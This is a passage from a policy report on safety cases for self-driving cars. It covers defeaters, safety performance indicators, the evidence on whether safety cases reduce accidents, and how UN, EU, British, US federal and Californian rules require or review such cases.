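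Defeaters do not remove the bias by themselves, because the author also chooses which doubts to include. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), which uses a small drone's battery as an example, warns that an unsystematic search for defeaters can be superficial and suffer from confirmation bias. In *Defeater Cards* (2026), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues write that engineers still describe defeaters inconsistently and in ways that are hard to review. They propose a standard form for recording each defeater and demonstrate it in two case studies. A standard form makes it easier to see which doubts remain open, and this might have helped with the Nimrod's unresolved 40%. But it could also become another document that staff fill in without thinking.

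### Indicators that show a claim is false

A safety performance indicator measures whether a claim still holds once the system is in service. Suppose a company claims that its cars illegally pass fewer than one in 10,000 stopped school buses, and its cars encounter 3,000 of them a week. At the claimed limit, it should see about one violation every three weeks. If the true rate is one in 500, it will see about six a week and can withdraw the claim long before a car hits a child. Managers should decide in advance how to respond if violations exceed the limit, because afterwards they may be tempted to dismiss them as edge cases.

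Indicators can be lagging, such as injuries, or leading, such as near misses. In an October 2026 paper, the European Commission tested two leading indicators on recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to the vehicle regulation website GlobalAutoRegs. The better one, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time.

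That is useful for monitoring a fleet but not for judging single events. A threshold that catches 80% of crashes and wrongly flags 20% of normal stretches is roughly consistent with that score. If one stretch in 100,000 contains a crash, this threshold will produce 25,000 false alarms for every crash it catches. But a company with a large fleet could detect within a day that the share of flagged stretches had risen from 20% to 22% after a software update. The recordings came from human drivers, so the company would still have to show that the indicator predicts crashes in automated cars.

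### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

No controlled comparison appears to have shown that requiring safety cases reduces accidents. Governments tend to introduce these requirements after a disaster, together with other reforms. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988 and 167 people died, Britain required offshore operators to write safety cases and made a different regulator responsible for offshore safety. A later fall in accidents could have come from either change. Serious accidents are also rare enough that their number can fall by chance. An industry that averages four a decade will have two or fewer in 24% of decades even if nothing improves.

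Most of the evidence therefore comes from inquiries. *The Nimrod Review* concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. This is plausible, since the risk was among those left open, but Haddon-Cave was writing after the fire, when he knew which risk to look for.

Researchers could learn more by planting known flaws in realistic safety cases and counting how many the reviewers find, with and without explicit defeaters. SMIRK's published safety case would be a good place to start, because it passes over the poor results for the construction worker. The experiment would show whether reviewers catch errors, which is easier to measure than whether they prevent accidents, but it wouldn't show that catching those errors prevents accidents.

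### Approval before sale or investigation afterwards

In Europe and many other places, vehicles need type approval, in which a public authority checks the design before the vehicle goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA looks for defects afterwards. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) points out that bad evidence is therefore mainly a risk in the approval file under type approval, and in companies' post-sale reports under self-certification.

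| Rules | Who writes the case | Who reads it beforehand | Standard | What happens if a claim fails | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Manufacturer | National approval authority | At least as safe as a competent and careful driver | Manufacturer must report serious events, and the authority can reassess | Not in force before late January 2027 |
| EU rules | Manufacturer | National approval authority | No more risk than comparable manual driving | Authority can require corrections or withdraw approval | In force since 2022, amended in March 2026 |
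| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Manufacturer, through the UN rules | Approval authority; the transport secretary then decides on authorisation | Careful and competent drivers, and safer roads overall | Data demands, sanctions and independent investigation | Full system expected in the second half of 2027 |
| US federal rules | No general requirement | Nobody | Existing vehicle standards, and no unreasonable risk | NHTSA investigation and recall | Voluntary guidance in preparation; bill pending |
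| California | Permit applicant, under a 2025 proposal | Department of Motor Vehicles | Safe to operate on public roads | Suspension of permits | Permit system in force |

### The UN and EU rules

After the vote that UN News reported in June 2026, countries still have six months from 30 July to object to Regulation 185, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026). If no more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect at the end of that period. A parallel text, known as a global technical regulation, is for countries such as the United States that do not use type approval. Each country decides how much of it to put into national law. China says its rules build on that text and add detail, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

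Under both texts, assessors rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management system and reports from the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* explains. This approach suits learned software, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on the skill of the person who reads the safety case.

A vehicle approved in one country is normally approved in all the others that apply the regulation. Switzerland asked whether the rules on authorities' competence also covered countries that accept an approval, and Britain answered that they covered only the authority granting it. One capable authority could therefore save dozens of others from repeating the assessment. But if the authority granting the approval is weak, a bad safety argument could be accepted in all of these countries, and manufacturers would have a reason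 to apply to the least demanding authority.

The countries involved are already discussing gaps in the text. A British paper from September 2026 lists requirements with no matching instructions for assessors, and instructions with no matching requirement. Other British papers raise questions about what a car must do after a collision has stopped it and what it should do when remote support does not arrive. Japan has proposed reviewing end-to-end systems, because investigators may be unable to find out why a single network made a mistake. These questions arose in the Cruise, Waymo and Tesla cases, and assessors will have to use their own judgement on them at first.

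The EU has required a similar document since 2022. According to the regulation on EUR-Lex, manufacturers must demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime, because performance tests alone are not enough for such complex systems. The rules originally limited approval to small production runs. The Commission amended them in March 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). Recitals published by Europalov, apparently from the draft, propose lifting the limit for automated valet parking first. This is a sensible place to start because parking is slow and the operating domain is narrow.

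European authorities also have to check that a manufacturer keeps building what they approved. This check catches a batch of bad brakes. But every car can match the approved design and still miss the same pedestrian, so only evidence from the road can reveal a false claim about perception.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, and CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* expects it to be fully in effect in the second half of 2027. The transport secretary will authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally, and will judge this with particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) consultation proposed ten principles, including responding to hazards and staying within the vehicle's operating limits. The requirement for a safety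 case comes from the UN regulation, as part of type approval. The government has not yet consulted on how authorisation will work.

The draft sets no numerical target. The government argues that early British fleets will be too small to prove they meet one, that local crash data are unreliable, and that crash figures arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle. This argument holds for deaths but is less convincing for injuries. Waymo's American benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. If a fleet drove about 800,000 miles without an injury crash, that would show with 95% confidence that its rate was below this average. Fifty cars each driving 100 miles a day could cover that distance in under six months, and a fleet as safe as Waymo's would do so without an injury crash more often than not. The human rate may be lower on British roads, which would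 require more miles.

The Act's comparison with careful and competent drivers poses a harder problem. The draft requires any comparison to represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, but no crash rate exists for such drivers. Waymo's published comparisons, which the consultation cites as encouraging evidence, would therefore not meet this requirement.

The government therefore wants to assess behaviour, and two of its agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. It reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers. A short driving test works reasonably well for people because an examiner can assume that someone who stops for one pedestrian will recognise another in different clothes. SMIRK's trouble with the construction worker shows that this assumption can fail for learned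 software. A 40-hour test drive without a serious error rules out only error rates above about one in 13 hours. An examiner's assessment can support part of the safety case, but it cannot replace evidence about rare failures.

Once vehicles are on the road, the Act lets the government demand data and impose sanctions, and it provides for independent investigations. The transport secretary must publish a yearly report on how the vehicles perform. That report could include safety performance indicators for individual claims, which would give the public more information than a single crash rate.

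### The United States

Federal vehicle standards do not explicitly address driverless systems, according to *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026). NHTSA asked for comments on the global text in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Countries in the underlying agreement are expected to start a process for adopting some or all of the text, but a country that decides it cannot do so only has to explain why in writing.

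Consumer Reports (2026) warned in its response that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" if NHTSA adopted them without independent assessment of the manufacturers' claims. It suggested that the agency or independent experts could assess those claims. It also wants companies to report mileage and to say after each incident whether the car had left its operating domain or used remote assistance. Outsiders needed this kind of information to judge several of the failures described earlier.

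NHTSA is instead preparing voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until the end of July 2027. The guidance may help a company write a better argument, but it doesn't require anyone to read that argument. Other federal work aims to remove obstacles. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes a search for "vestigial" standards that add cost without much safety benefit.

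Without a safety case on file, a defect investigator has to reconstruct what the company believed and why. NHTSA's long lists of questions to Waymo and Tesla serve partly to do this. If the agency already had the safety case, it could start by asking which claim had failed and which other claims depended on it.

Congress could still create a requirement, possibly through the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill that two leading members of the House transportation committee introduced in May 2026 (NACo, 2026). The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Wilson (2026) reported in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that campaigners wanted Democrats to abandon it. The committee's likely next leader wants to use it as the starting point for a 2027 bill, while Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, argues for a fresh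 start. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, so a federal requirement will probably have to wait for the new Congress.

California has its own permit system, under which the Department of Motor Vehicles must be satisfied that driverless cars are safe to operate on public roads. In April 2025 the department proposed that applicants submit a safety case, which would let an official see the argument before the cars carry passengers. The department can also act quickly when a claim fails, as it did when it suspended Cruise, but it depends on companies to report incidents fully.

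Other states are now writing rules for driverless trucks amid public opposition and some litigation, as Chenoweth (2026) reports in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*. Consumer Reports wants any federal law to leave states free to collect data and regulate how the vehicles operate. Without a federal reviewer, a truck could cross from a state where an official has read its safety case into one where no official has.
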